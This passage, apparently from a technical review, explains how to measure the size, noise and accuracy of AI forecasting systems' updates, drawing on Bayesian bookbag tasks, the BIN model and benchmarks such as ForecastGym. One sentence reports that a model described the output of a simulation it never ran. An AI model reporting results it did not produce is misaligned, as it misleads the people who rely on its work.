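With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and ten reports, noise adds 2 × 10 × 0.05² = 0.05. An AI system that weighed every piece of news perfectly but had this much noise would therefore show an average excess volatility of 0.05, about two-thirds of the 0.074 average for the large-step updaters studied by Atanasov and colleagues.

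If the errors follow a bell curve, two of the system's reports on identical evidence would differ by 1.13s on average, or 5.6 points. Over ten dates with no news, the system would have an update frequency of nearly 10 and an update magnitude of about 6 points. Superforecasters averaged 5.1 forecasts and 11 points, so by these two measures alone, a system whose updates were pure noise would appear more skilled than they were.

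### Measuring the noise and subtracting it

To measure noise, the tester runs the system several times on the same evidence. Suppose five runs for one date give 62%, 70%, 66%, 58% and 64%. Their mean is 64%, and the squared differences from it add up to 80. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of runs, gives a variance of 20 squared points, or 0.0020 on the probability scale, and a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If the errors on different dates are independent, the tester adds up the variances for all dates, doubles the sum and subtracts it from the measured excess volatility. Ten dates with this variance would give a correction of 0.04.

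The errors are usually not independent when the system can see its previous forecast. If a run starts 8 points too high, the next forecast may also be too high. Errors that persist add less to each change, so doubling the variances would subtract too much. The tester should instead repeat the whole stream from the beginning and calculate the variance of each change across runs. The correction is the sum of these variances, plus the variances of the first and last forecasts. When the errors are independent, this gives the same correction as doubling the variances.

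Either correction requires fixed evidence. If each run does its own search, one may find an important article that another misses, so part of the difference between them reflects real information. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, collected about 30 runs on each of 15 Metaculus questions, with separate web searches for every run. For 59 college basketball games, they saved scouting reports in advance so that searches couldn't add variation. This still doesn't quite isolate noise, because they had three reports written on each team from different points of view, and each of the nine runs on a game read a different pair.

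Asking a model to predict where its runs will diverge can't replace repeating them. Reber and colleagues asked models to predict which factual questions their own forecasts of an event would disagree about. The predictions matched the actual disagreements less often than a random reshuffling of the same items did.

A few runs per date are enough to estimate average noise. Two runs on each of 100 dates give the average variance with a standard error of about 14%, if the errors are independent and normally distributed. Judging whether a particular update was noise takes more runs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), which applies a similar subtraction to tests of AI-written code, notes that the resulting estimate can be negative when the true value is near zero. The same can happen to the corrected movement of a system that hardly updates. Negative values should stay in the average,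 because replacing them with zeros would make such systems look more responsive than they are.

Another option is to average the runs for each date and measure the updates in the averaged stream. With five independent runs, the noise contribution falls from 2Ts² to a fifth of that. Alur and colleagues found it hard to beat a simple average when combining runs. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averages of human forecasts improve accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. But averaging can't correct a mistake that every run makes. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports only modest and inconsistent gains from averaging ten runs when four models ranked business ventures, and attributes this to errors that runs of the same model share.

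### How noisy current models are

The standard deviation of 5 probability points used above is only an illustration, because published figures in those units are hard to find for current models' forecasts of events. The closest figures come from related tasks.

*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) made three forecasts from each of 6,075 survey responses, using identical inputs each time. About 96% of the variance was between responses and 4% between repeated calls. That 4% is not negligible, because it corresponds to a standard deviation one-fifth as large as the total. For probability forecasts with a total standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the same share would mean 5 points of noise.

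Noise was more of a problem in *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), which had AI agents analyse the same simulated data repeatedly and reach yes-or-no conclusions. Two runs on the same data reached different conclusions 12% of the time for the model Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. Run-to-run variation made up 26%, 41% and 46% of the variance in a single decision, respectively. These percentages don't show how many points a probability forecast would vary between runs, because a small shift in a model's assessment can turn a yes into a no.

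ForecastGym's results allow a rough upper estimate of the noise in event forecasts. Tao and colleagues made only one forecast per date in each version of their test, so they couldn't separate noise from updating. But they ran Gemini 3.8 Flash once with its previous forecast, rationale and notes, and once without the notes. Given the same evidence, the two sets of forecasts differed by an average of 2.5 points, which includes both noise and any effect of the notes. If the noise is normally distributed and equally large in both versions, its standard deviation is therefore at most about 2.2 points. Noise of that size would add only about 0.01 to excess volatility over ten reports. Systems that search for their own evidence, or have no memory, may be much noisier.

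### Bias, information and noise

Noise also matters for understanding why superforecasters are accurate. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduced the BIN model, which explains differences in accuracy through three components. Bias is a systematic tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts related to what happens, and noise is the part that isn't.

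They illustrate the difference between information and noise with coins. A forecaster has to predict whether two tosses will both land heads, and learns the result of the first toss. The correct forecast is 50% after heads and 0% after tails, and all of that variation is information. Now suppose the forecaster also learns the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the second one. The forecast is then 100% if both reported tosses are heads and 0% otherwise. It still averages 25%, the true probability of two heads, so it is unbiased. Its variance is 0.1875, but its covariance with the outcome is only 0.0625, and the remaining 0.125 is noise.

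For real events, the model assumes that all relevant signals add up to a number Z\*, and that the event happens if Z\* is above zero. Z\* is normally distributed with a variance of 1 and a mean that matches the base rate. A forecaster has an imperfect impression of it, Z, which is also normally distributed. Then:

- bias = mean of Z − mean of Z\*
- information = covariance of Z and Z\*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete)
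- noise = variance of Z − information

The forecaster reports the probability Φ(Z / √(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula is correct for someone whose impression has no bias or noise, and the model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise.

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to the Good Judgment Project's yes-or-no questions, using the forecasts that stood 30 days before each question resolved. They then estimated how much of the difference in Brier scores between two groups came from each component. These estimates depend on the order in which the components change, so they averaged over all six orders. The table shows superforecasters' advantage as a percentage of the other group's Brier score.

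| Superforecasters compared with | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people in ordinary teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 33.3% |
| Untrained people working alone | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% | 46.6% |

Lower noise accounts for about half of the advantage in both comparisons. The researchers conclude that superforecasters owe their advantage more to discipline than to unusually perceptive readings of the news. Noise reduction also explains most of the benefit of training (6.2 of 7.0 percentage points for people working alone). That fits the finding that training made updates smaller, since a less noisy forecaster makes and later reverses fewer random changes.

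Noise in the BIN model includes any response to irrelevant information, not only variation between runs. A system that always added 10 points after a meaningless headline would be noisy in this sense, even if it gave identical answers in every run. The model also counts overconfidence as noise, and may count errors that don't fit its assumptions. Repeated runs therefore measure only part of BIN noise, and subtracting that part doesn't show that the remaining updates are justified.

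The method also needs many questions. In the researchers' simulations, the estimates became much more precise as the number of questions rose from 10 to 200. Turtel and colleagues used the method on versions of the language model GPT-OSS-120B, with five forecasts on each of 965 questions. Two versions had almost identical Brier scores, 0.1653 and 0.1648 on the 0-to-1 scale, but one was clearly less noisy. The less noisy version would be the better choice for someone who acts on single forecasts.

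### A worked example

Suppose a tester asks an AI system every two weeks whether two countries will sign a ceasefire by 30 June. The system can see its previous forecast. One superforecaster reads the same evidence on the same dates and provides the reference stream. The countries sign. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Date | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 30% | 38% | 38% | 55% | 47% | 70% |
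| Superforecaster | 25% | 30% | 30% | 42% | 50% | 80% |

The tester can calculate the whole profile from these twelve numbers and the outcome.

| Measure | AI system | Superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Update frequency | 5 | 5 |
| Confirmations | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Update magnitude | 14 points | 13.75 points |
| Update magnitude in log-odds | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Net change from first to last forecast | +40 points | +55 points |
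| Excess volatility, uncorrected | −0.025 | −0.034 |
| Brier score of first forecast (0 to 1) | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Brier score of last forecast (0 to 1) | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Last forecast with updates 30% smaller | 58% | 63.5% |
| Last forecast with updates 30% larger | 82% | 96.5% |

The AI system's four updates are 8, 17, 8 and 23 points, which average 14. To measure the updates in log-odds, the tester converts each forecast p to ln(p / (1 − p)) and takes the differences between successive values. The updates are then 0.36, 0.69, 0.32 and 0.97, with an average of 0.58. A change in log-odds equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that would justify it, so an update of 0.58 matches evidence with a ratio of e^0.58, or about 1.8.

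Log-odds are also symmetric around 50%. Going from 10% to 20% and going from 90% to 80% both require a likelihood ratio of 2.25, in opposite directions. One measure that Yuan and colleagues use divides each change by the average of the two forecasts, so the first change counts as 67% and the second as only 12%. The measured size of an update would then depend on whether the question was about a leader falling or surviving.

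The AI system moved in the same direction as the superforecaster in four of the five intervals, counting one in which neither moved. In the other interval, it fell by 8 points while the superforecaster rose by 8. The system's updates totaled 56 points and the superforecaster's totaled 55, a ratio of 1.02. The totals were close because the system's larger early updates offset a smaller final one. It moved 1.6 times as far as the superforecaster on the first update and 1.4 times as far on the second, but only 0.77 times as far on the last and largest. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people, who overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Because the system's 8-point fall reversed some of its earlier movement, its net change was only 73% of the superforecaster's.

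The squared changes add up to 0.0946, and the jump from 70% to the outcome adds 0.09. Subtracting the initial uncertainty of 0.21 gives an excess volatility of −0.025. Suppose the tester repeats the whole stream and finds that the standard deviation between runs is 5 percentage points for each change and 4 points for the first and last forecasts. The noise correction is then 5 × 0.0025 + 2 × 0.0016 = 0.016, which lowers the excess volatility to −0.041. As in the Assad example, the figure for a single stream means little by itself.

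The rescaling check, which asks whether larger or smaller updates would have given a better last forecast, also means little for one question. The AI system's forecast rose and the event happened, so larger updates were bound to help. Across many questions, the tester can calculate the multiplier that would have given the best average Brier score for last forecasts. If d is the last forecast minus the first on each question, the best multiplier is

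k = sum of (outcome − first forecast) × d / sum of d²,

ignoring the limits at 0% and 100%. A value well above 1 means that the system had not moved far enough from its first forecasts by the end, and a value well below 1 means that it had moved too far. Noise pushes k below 1. If a perfect Bayesian's forecasts moved by a typical 20 points from first to last, independent errors of 5 points would lower k from 1 to about 0.94. A system with a k of 1 and a lot of noise may therefore be underreacting to the evidence.

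The tester then averages each measure across questions. Tao and colleagues and Turtel and colleagues both calculate the margin of error by repeatedly drawing random samples of questions, each with all its forecasts. Forecasts on the same question share an outcome, so treating them as independent would overstate the precision.

### From patterns to faults

Small updates are good evidence of skill if the first forecasts are accurate, repeated runs agree, k is close to 1, and the system makes large updates when the evidence is strong. Several faults can also produce small updates, but most of them affect other measures in the profile too.

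Inertia is easiest to confuse with hedging. Alur and colleagues report that language models often pull their answers towards 50%, for example by saying 60% when 85% would be right. Suppose a system weighs evidence correctly but halves the log-odds of every answer. A forecast that should move from 20% to 80% then moves from 33% to 67%, so the system seems to update too little. Unlike an inert system, it also gives first forecasts that are too close to 50%. Doubling every answer's log-odds would fix both problems but also double any noise in the log-odds, so the tester should measure noise after any such correction.

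Counting the same news repeatedly produces a smooth series of small updates, which can look particularly skilful. Suppose one story with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 appears in five newspapers. A system that starts at 50% and treats each report as new will climb to 88% instead of stopping at 60%. The squared changes between its forecasts add up to only 0.03. But the event happens 60% of the time, so when the jumps to the outcome are included, average excess volatility is about 0.10. Ordinary noise, by contrast, appears mostly in the changes between forecasts, and repeated runs reveal it before the question resolves.

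The table lists the typical signs of each fault and a test that could confirm it. A system may have several faults at once, and one can hide another. For example, noise can make an inert system's average update look the right size.

| Fault | Typical pattern | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Many confirmations; changes smaller than the reference stream's; last forecasts hardly better than first ones; k above 1 | Add strong new evidence and compare the change with the reference stream's |
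| Noise | Frequent changes in both directions, even without news; poor agreement with the reference stream's direction; positive excess volatility that shrinks after correction | Repeat the runs on identical evidence |
| Poor first forecast | Large early changes in the right direction; inaccurate first forecasts but accurate last ones | Start the system from the reference stream's first forecast and see whether its later updates match |
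| Repeated counting of the same news | A run of changes in one direction after the reference stream has levelled off; overconfident last forecasts; k below 1 | Add a reworded copy of a story the system has already read |
| Hedging | First and last forecasts both too close to 50%; all changes too small by a similar factor in log-odds | Compare forecasts with outcomes at each level of probability |

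## How language models update when the right answer can be calculated

In an artificial task, the experimenter sets the probabilities that produce the evidence, so Bayes' rule gives the correct forecast after each piece. Researchers can therefore tell whether a single small update was the right size or too small, which is rarely possible with real news.

### Two bags of chips

The best-known task of this kind comes from the psychologists Phillips and Edwards, who published it in 1966 as evidence that people are conservative Bayesians. An experimenter has two bags of poker chips. Suppose 70% of the chips in one bag are red and 30% are blue, and the other bag has the opposite mix. The experimenter picks a bag at random, then repeatedly draws a chip from it, shows it and puts it back. After each draw, the participant gives the probability that the bag is the mostly red one.

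A red chip has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33, in favour of the mostly red bag, and a blue chip has the same ratio against it. The correct odds are therefore 2.33 raised to the power of (reds − blues), regardless of the order of the chips. The table follows one sequence of draws, starting from 50%, for a Bayesian and for two people who misjudge the strength of every chip, where strength again means the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

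| Draw | Correct forecast | Treats chips as half their strength | Treats chips as 1.5 times their strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 70% | 60% | 78% |
| Red | 84% | 70% | 93% |
| Blue | 70% | 60% | 78% |
| Red | 84% | 70% | 93% |
| Red | 93% | 78% | 98% |
| Red | 97% | 84% | 99% |

On the last draw, the conservative participant moves by about 6 points, while the Bayesian moves by only 4 because they are already close to certainty. In log-odds, however, the conservative participant's update is half the correct size on every draw. Most of the studies below therefore compare updates in log-odds or compare whole forecasts with the correct ones.

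Augenblick and colleagues found that people in such tasks are also conservative because they underreact to the number of signals they receive. A long run of chips therefore changes their beliefs less than it should.

### Coherence and model size

The first tests on language models checked whether their predictions followed Bayesian rules. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gave models data from simple artificial processes and had them continue the sequences. Data that a model has made up contain no new information, so on average they shouldn't change its predictions (the martingale property). This held for short continuations, but predictions drifted over longer ones. The models were Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all long since superseded.

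Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared individual updates with those Bayes' rule requires. In one example, a person says that they prefer reading social observers, which should raise the odds that their favourite author is Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare. The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave each name before and after the remark. The change in log-odds is the model's actual update. They also recorded how probable the model found the remark if the person's favourite was Austen, and if it was Shakespeare. The ratio of these two probabilities is the model's own likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is the update that Bayes' rule requires.

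The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the required and actual updates, calculated here from 6,460 comparisons per model. It ranged from 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a version of Qwen 2.5 with about 15 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Across all models, the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

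A model that always moved a third as far as it should would still have a perfect coefficient of 1. The slope of the line relating actual to required updates better measures whether updates are the right size, and it was below 1 for every model. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 it was 0.46, so evidence with a ratio of 10 moved the model, on average, as if the ratio were about 2.9. Starting from 50%, the model would move to 74% instead of 91%.

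Scatter explains some of this shortfall, because the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the actual updates' spread to the required updates' spread. The largest Qwen model had a slope of 0.48 and a correlation of 0.74, so that ratio was about 0.65. Imran and colleagues couldn't fully explain the under-updating, but it was worse when the models assigned the evidence a very low probability. They tested only base models, which have had no training as assistants. Their measure also takes the model's own likelihoods as given, so a model could score perfectly even if it was wrong about what Austen's readers like.

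### BayesBench

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) adapted the bookbag task to conversations in which evidence arrives one turn at a time. It tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. At each step, it asked a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer letter. It rotated the letters between answers so that a general preference for "A" would cancel out.

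The simplest of the four environments is a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is (1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far). After 15 heads in 20 flips, that is 16/22, or 73%. The models received 100 flips from coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Their estimates usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller models' estimates stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0% or 100%.

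The wording of the question may explain part of this over-updating. The models had to predict the next flip and answer only "A" or "B". If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, always answering heads is right 75% of the time, while answering heads at random 75% of the time is right only 62.5% of the time. A model trained to give the best answer might therefore put nearly all its probability on heads without being overconfident about the coin. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that such probes do not directly measure a model's internal belief.

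The error also depended on how many flips each message contained. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average error was 26 points with one flip per message, 15 with ten and 18 with all 100 in one message. The differences between formats were smaller in larger models.

In the second environment, a model sees 50 ratings by one user, works out which of four types the user belongs to, and predicts the user's rating of another item. Samanta and colleagues took the types from real film ratings but hid the titles. They measured error as the percentage of probability that would have to move for the model's distribution to match the Bayesian one.

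| Model | Error about the user's type | Error about the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 61 | 28 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 47 | 66 |

The larger models were better at identifying the user's type but worse at using it to assign a probability to each rating. Models sometimes did better when told which type they had found most likely. Some error was unavoidable because the models were given only each type's average ratings, while the Bayesian calculation used the full distributions. The single-letter answer format may also have led the larger models to concentrate their probability on one rating, as with the coin.

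The other two environments use ordinary language, so they have no exact correct posterior. In one, models judged whether a Reddit poster was in the wrong in a personal conflict, with the community's verdict as the reference. They received the facts of each of 100 posts in stages, either as plain text or in conversation with a simulated poster. The models were slower to blame the poster in conversation than when reading plain text. This bias was strongest early, and the larger models reduced it as more damaging facts emerged.

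Scoring only the final verdicts would have hidden much of this. The remaining bias made those verdicts less accurate when the author was at fault and more accurate when the author wasn't, so average accuracy barely changed for most models.

In the last environment, models rated the urgency of 100 medical cases described by simulated patients, some of whom exaggerated or played down their symptoms. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models put about 80% probability on the patient's true reporting style, but their errors about urgency hardly fell as evidence came in. Even when patients reported their symptoms accurately, the models rated intermediate cases too close to the extremes. Depending on the model, they misclassified between 54% and 95% of "urgent" cases, often as emergencies.

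### What reasoning and code change

The models in BayesBench had to answer with a letter, without writing out any reasoning. Current forecasting systems usually reason at length before they answer, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) shows how much difference that reasoning makes.

The main test uses invented proteins so that models can't rely on remembered facts. The model receives a starting probability for each of eight protein classes, the exact rules for how likely each experimental result is for each class, and the results so far, and must calculate the new probabilities. Without reasoning, recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 often picked the right class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, their answers were almost exactly right however many results they had seen, and the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

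A harder version has no formula for the answer and requires a simulation. Using only reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, correctly identified the need for a simulation but then reported the output of one it had never run. When the researchers let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

These results make much of the earlier evidence outdated, because under-updating by a base model, or over-updating by a model restricted to a one-letter answer, is weak evidence about a 2026 system that can write out its working. But telling a model to be Bayesian may not be enough to make it update correctly. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that large models' answers correlated moderately with the correct posteriors, and that the remaining deviations persisted when the prompt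 told the models to follow Bayes' rule.

Filbry and colleagues also used ForecastBench questions to ask models for the probabilities of related events, which have to follow certain rules. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% on a review site than at least 90%. When each question went to a separate chat, the answers broke these rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, Gemini's answers broke them in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma's in one. A system that starts a new session for each week's forecast is more like the separate chats, so its forecasts may be inconsistent from week to week even if it updates correctly within each session.

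### Longer interactions and laboratory data

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tests whether good updating lasts. In its simplest game, a model plays repeatedly against an opponent who is one of two types. The two types choose actions A and B with different known probabilities, so this is the bookbag task with actions in place of chips. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

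The researchers measured beliefs by asking the models directly and by training a simple statistical predictor, called a probe, to recover the opponent's type from the models' internal activity. They calculated the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient for both. The internal beliefs were much more coherent than the stated ones in the early rounds, but the coefficient for internal beliefs fell below half its starting value by round 10. In a poker game and a hidden-identity game, it fell that far by turn 3. For Llama, the slope began at about 1 and then fell, so internal updates started at the right size and became too small.

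Some of this decline could come from the difficulty of measuring beliefs near certainty. In the bookbag example, if the seventh chip is also red, the forecast should rise from 96.7% to 98.6%, which is as large a change in log-odds as going from 50% to 70%. If a probe or the model's stated answer can't distinguish 97% from 99%, the model will appear to have stopped updating. But the researchers also found that the first and most recent actions were easier to recover from Llama's internal activity than those in the middle, which suggests that the model did not retain all the evidence equally well.

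*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite error. The researchers had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models choose batches of experiments, such as combinations of chemicals for a reaction, and see the results of each batch before choosing the next. Another model read the five models' reasoning and estimated the probability they gave to each ingredient being in the best combination. The researchers also inferred beliefs from the models' choices of experiments.

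The correct posterior isn't known here, so Akke and colleagues used the martingale regression and compared movement with the reduction in uncertainty. Both tests showed overreaction at every step. The first update was roughly three times as large as the average later one, which the researchers interpret as the data overwriting most of the prior belief. The result was similar when they replaced chemical names with meaningless labels, so detailed background knowledge didn't stop the models from overreacting.

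Random errors in measuring beliefs also look like overreaction, so the researchers corrected for them. In the regression, they used the belief from one step earlier to separate real differences between beliefs from measurement error, because the error in that earlier measurement doesn't affect the next update. When they added noise to the beliefs of a simulated Bayesian, the uncorrected tests wrongly showed overreaction, while the corrected tests gave results close to zero.

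The correction can't remove consistent exaggeration. The extracted beliefs were overconfident, and Akke and colleagues could not tell whether the models were overconfident or the reader that extracted beliefs from their reasoning had exaggerated them. If the reader turned every mild preference into a strong one, beliefs would seem to change too much. The large first update is also weak evidence of overreaction by itself, because a Bayesian with a vague prior should update most on the first data. The consistent results of the two tests are better evidence.

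### Why the errors point in different directions

| Study | Source of the measured beliefs | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Imran and colleagues | Probabilities of words, without reasoning | Updates too small |
| Samanta and colleagues, coin, smaller models | Probabilities of answer letters | Too small |
| Samanta and colleagues, coin, larger models | Probabilities of answer letters | Often too large |
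| Sobotka and colleagues | Internal activity and stated answers | Increasingly too small |
| Akke and colleagues | Written reasoning and choices | Too large |
| Filbry and colleagues, formula available | Stated probabilities after reasoning | Almost none |

The strength of the evidence could explain some of these differences, but it can't explain all of them. Akke and colleagues cite work by Bini, Cong and others (2026) in which language models, like people, overreacted to weak signals. A single coin flip is weak evidence about the coin's bias, and a few noisy experiments are weak evidence about thousands of possible combinations. But small and large models made opposite errors on the same kinds of coin flips. In the repeated game, Llama's updates shrank even though an opponent's action in round 10 is as informative as one in round 1.

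The length of the history probably matters too, since a model with a long history has more to combine and may lose some of it. Akke and colleagues also point to earlier work in which models became more entrenched in their initial views when they reasoned further without new data. Rereading one's own argument is a different task from receiving a table of results, so a model could become entrenched in the first and overreact in the second.

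How beliefs are measured matters at least as much. Sobotka and colleagues found that the same model's internal and stated beliefs were not equally coherent, so a result about one may not apply to the other. For someone using a forecasting system, the stated probability matters most. Internal beliefs help locate a fault, because a model may have registered the evidence but failed to use it in its answer.

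None of this supports a general claim that language models update too much or too little.

### From chips to news

The bookbag task leaves most of a forecaster's work untested. It provides the likelihood ratio, or the numbers needed to calculate it, and each chip is drawn independently. A forecaster who reads that a minister has resigned has to estimate the ratio and judge how much of the news their forecast already reflects.

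Mistakes in these judgements can easily outweigh mistakes in arithmetic. Suppose the resignation has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but a system treats it as 3. Starting from 50%, the system will arrive at 75% instead of 60%, even if it applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The medical cases in BayesBench are closer to this than the coin is, because the model has to judge how strongly a patient's words support a diagnosis. The models also handled intermediate probabilities badly in these cases, though they were old models that answered without reasoning.

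Artificial tasks are more useful for ruling out explanations than for predicting accuracy on real events. If a system fails the bookbag task in its normal configuration, there is little reason to trust its updates on news. If it passes but still underreacts to news, the cause is more likely to be how it finds evidence, judges the strength of that evidence or carries forward its earlier forecasts than its arithmetic.

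Imran and colleagues' method can help separate these faults on real questions. Before showing a system a news item, the tester asks it how probable such news would be if the event were going to happen, and how probable if it weren't. Suppose the system's first answer for a lost parliamentary vote is 1.5 times its second, and it then raises its forecast from 20% to 27%. That update is consistent with its own judgement of the evidence. If the ratio for similar votes across many past cases turns out to be 3, the update was still too small, because the system underestimated the strength of the evidence.

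## How AI forecasters update on real events

In tests on real questions, some AI systems barely changed their forecasts when the news changed, while others changed them a lot when little had happened. Sometimes the same model did both in two set-ups that differed mainly in whether it could see its earlier forecast. AI systems do worse than prediction markets partly because of the size of their updates, but missed news seems to matter more.

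### Following the crowd

Yuan and colleagues tested whether models change their forecasts in the same direction as people do. Their benchmark, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs, each made up of a Metaculus question and a news item. For each pair, they record whether the model's forecast goes up, goes down or stays the same after it receives the news. They do the same for the crowd's forecast over the same period and count how often the two match.

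They tested three small reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and three standard models from the same families.

| Model | Standard version matched the crowd | Reasoning version matched the crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 23.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 26.0% | 35.3% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 22.0% | 33.6% |

These figures use the probabilities the models stated. The range was 21% to 34% when the researchers instead inferred confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to the words in their answers. Picking one of the three labels at random would match the crowd a third of the time, so most of these results are worse than chance. Formatting failures may explain some of the low results. The models had about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) to reason and answer, and the researchers gave the lowest possible score to any answer their software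 couldn't read.

When the researchers asked directly for the direction of the change, the Llama reasoning model's matches rose to 49%. When the models received every news item since the question opened, instead of only the latest, Llama's matches fell to 44% on the direct question and from 33.6% to 30.1% on stated probabilities. With all the news, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrongly answered "up" to the direct question in 278 cases where the crowd hadn't moved, compared with 221 when it saw one item. Showing the models the crowd's current forecast didn't help either.

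Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models' updates are "heavily underresponsive". Their measures of update size can't establish this, because they square the difference between the model's change and the crowd's. A model that moves 20 points when the crowd moves 5 gets the same error as one that moves 5 when the crowd moves 20. The paper also doesn't report the error of a model that never updates, which would show whether the models' updates were better than not updating at all.

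The conversion of the crowd's probabilities causes another problem. If the crowd gives the correct answer a probability P, its converted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = log₂(2P).

The crowd's score can't exceed 0.73, its value when P = 100% and x is 1. A crowd that moves from 50% to 95% gains 0.22, while a model that makes the same move gains about 0.45 on its own scale. The model would seem to have moved twice as far as it should, and one that moved half as far would look almost perfect. In such cases the conversion, if anything, hides real under-reaction rather than creating a false impression of it.

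The paper's scores for the crowd and the model may not even be comparable. It defines the crowd's score as confidence in the correct answer and the model's as the probability of a yes. When the answer is no, the two should move in opposite directions, and the paper doesn't state whether the researchers reversed one of them.

The best evidence of inertia in EvolveCast is that the two larger reasoning models favoured "still" on the direct question. These models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters and saw only a headline and a short extract. The coarse answer scale hid any small updates in their stated probabilities. They followed the crowd badly, but the study doesn't establish that current forecasting systems update too little.

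### What memory does to the size of updates

ForecastGym's results are easier to interpret because it changes one component at a time. Tao and colleagues ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on 144 settled questions with the same search results and varied only what the model carried over from one date to the next. They compared changes in its forecasts with changes in the market price, which the model couldn't see.

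| What the model could use, besides the question | Average update | Size relative to the market's | Same direction as the market | Brier score, all dates (0 to 1) | Brier score, last date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest results, previous forecast, rationale and notes | 4.5 points | 0.76 | 59% | 0.228 | 0.218 |
| Latest results, previous forecast and rationale | 4.9 points | 0.83 | 59% | 0.232 | 0.221 |
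| All results so far | 5.9 points | 0.91 | 49% | 0.232 | 0.227 |
| Keyword search over all results so far | 7.5 points | 1.10 | 46% | 0.241 | 0.249 |
| Latest results only | 8.4 points | 1.24 | 50% | 0.237 | 0.230 |

With notes, the model's forecasts moved about three-quarters as far as the market's. With only the latest results, they moved further than the market's and matched its direction no more often than chance.

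The two versions that could see the previous forecast updated in the same direction as the market 59% of the time, compared with 46% to 50% for the three that couldn't. Rereading all the old evidence made the updates smaller but didn't improve their direction. So some of the jumpiness came from search results that changed from date to date, and some from forming a new estimate each time. The paper gives no margin of error for the direction figures, so the exact gap is uncertain.

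A rough calculation gives the extra noise needed to produce the difference. If the changes follow a bell curve, average sizes of 8.4 and 4.5 points correspond to standard deviations of about 10.5 and 5.6 points. Each change contains the errors of two forecasts, so the extra error in each forecast would need a standard deviation of √((10.5² − 5.6²) / 2), or about 6.3 points. Independent errors of that size would add 0.063², or about 0.004, to the Brier score. Removing all memory worsened the score by 0.010 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.018), so noise could account for much of the loss, although forgetting useful evidence probably contributed too.

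The versions that made smaller updates mostly scored better, as human forecasters who make smaller updates do. The exception was the keyword search version, which made smaller updates than the version with no memory but scored worse. It was also the only version significantly worse than the main one on both measures. The model had to choose its own keywords, and a poor search could have missed the most important evidence.

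Comparing five versions of one model can't show whether smaller updates caused the better scores, because each change to the memory also changed the information the model had. The version with notes had evidence from earlier dates that the version without memory had lost, and this could have improved its forecasts whatever the size of its updates. Tao and colleagues also ran each version only once. To isolate the effect of size, they would need to start from the same evidence and forecasts, then shrink or enlarge the updates. When researchers did this with human forecasts, shrinking the updates made the forecasts less accurate.

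It is also unclear whether moving 0.76 times as far as the market is under-reaction. If two new stories each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, a market that starts at 50% and takes in both should rise to 69%. A system that starts at the same point but finds only one story should rise to 60%, about half as far, even if it weighs its evidence correctly.

### When notes preserve a mistake

The clearest case of inertia in ForecastGym is a question about whether Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, would raise interest rates in September. Tao and colleagues tested four models with notes, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. All four lowered their forecasts of a rate rise as their notes kept focusing on softer inflation. The market's forecast rose, and the bank raised rates. The models updated by small amounts, so counting their updates wouldn't have revealed the error.

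The researchers chose this case because it was the largest miss that all the models shared when the market was right. It is an example of what can go wrong with notes, so it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

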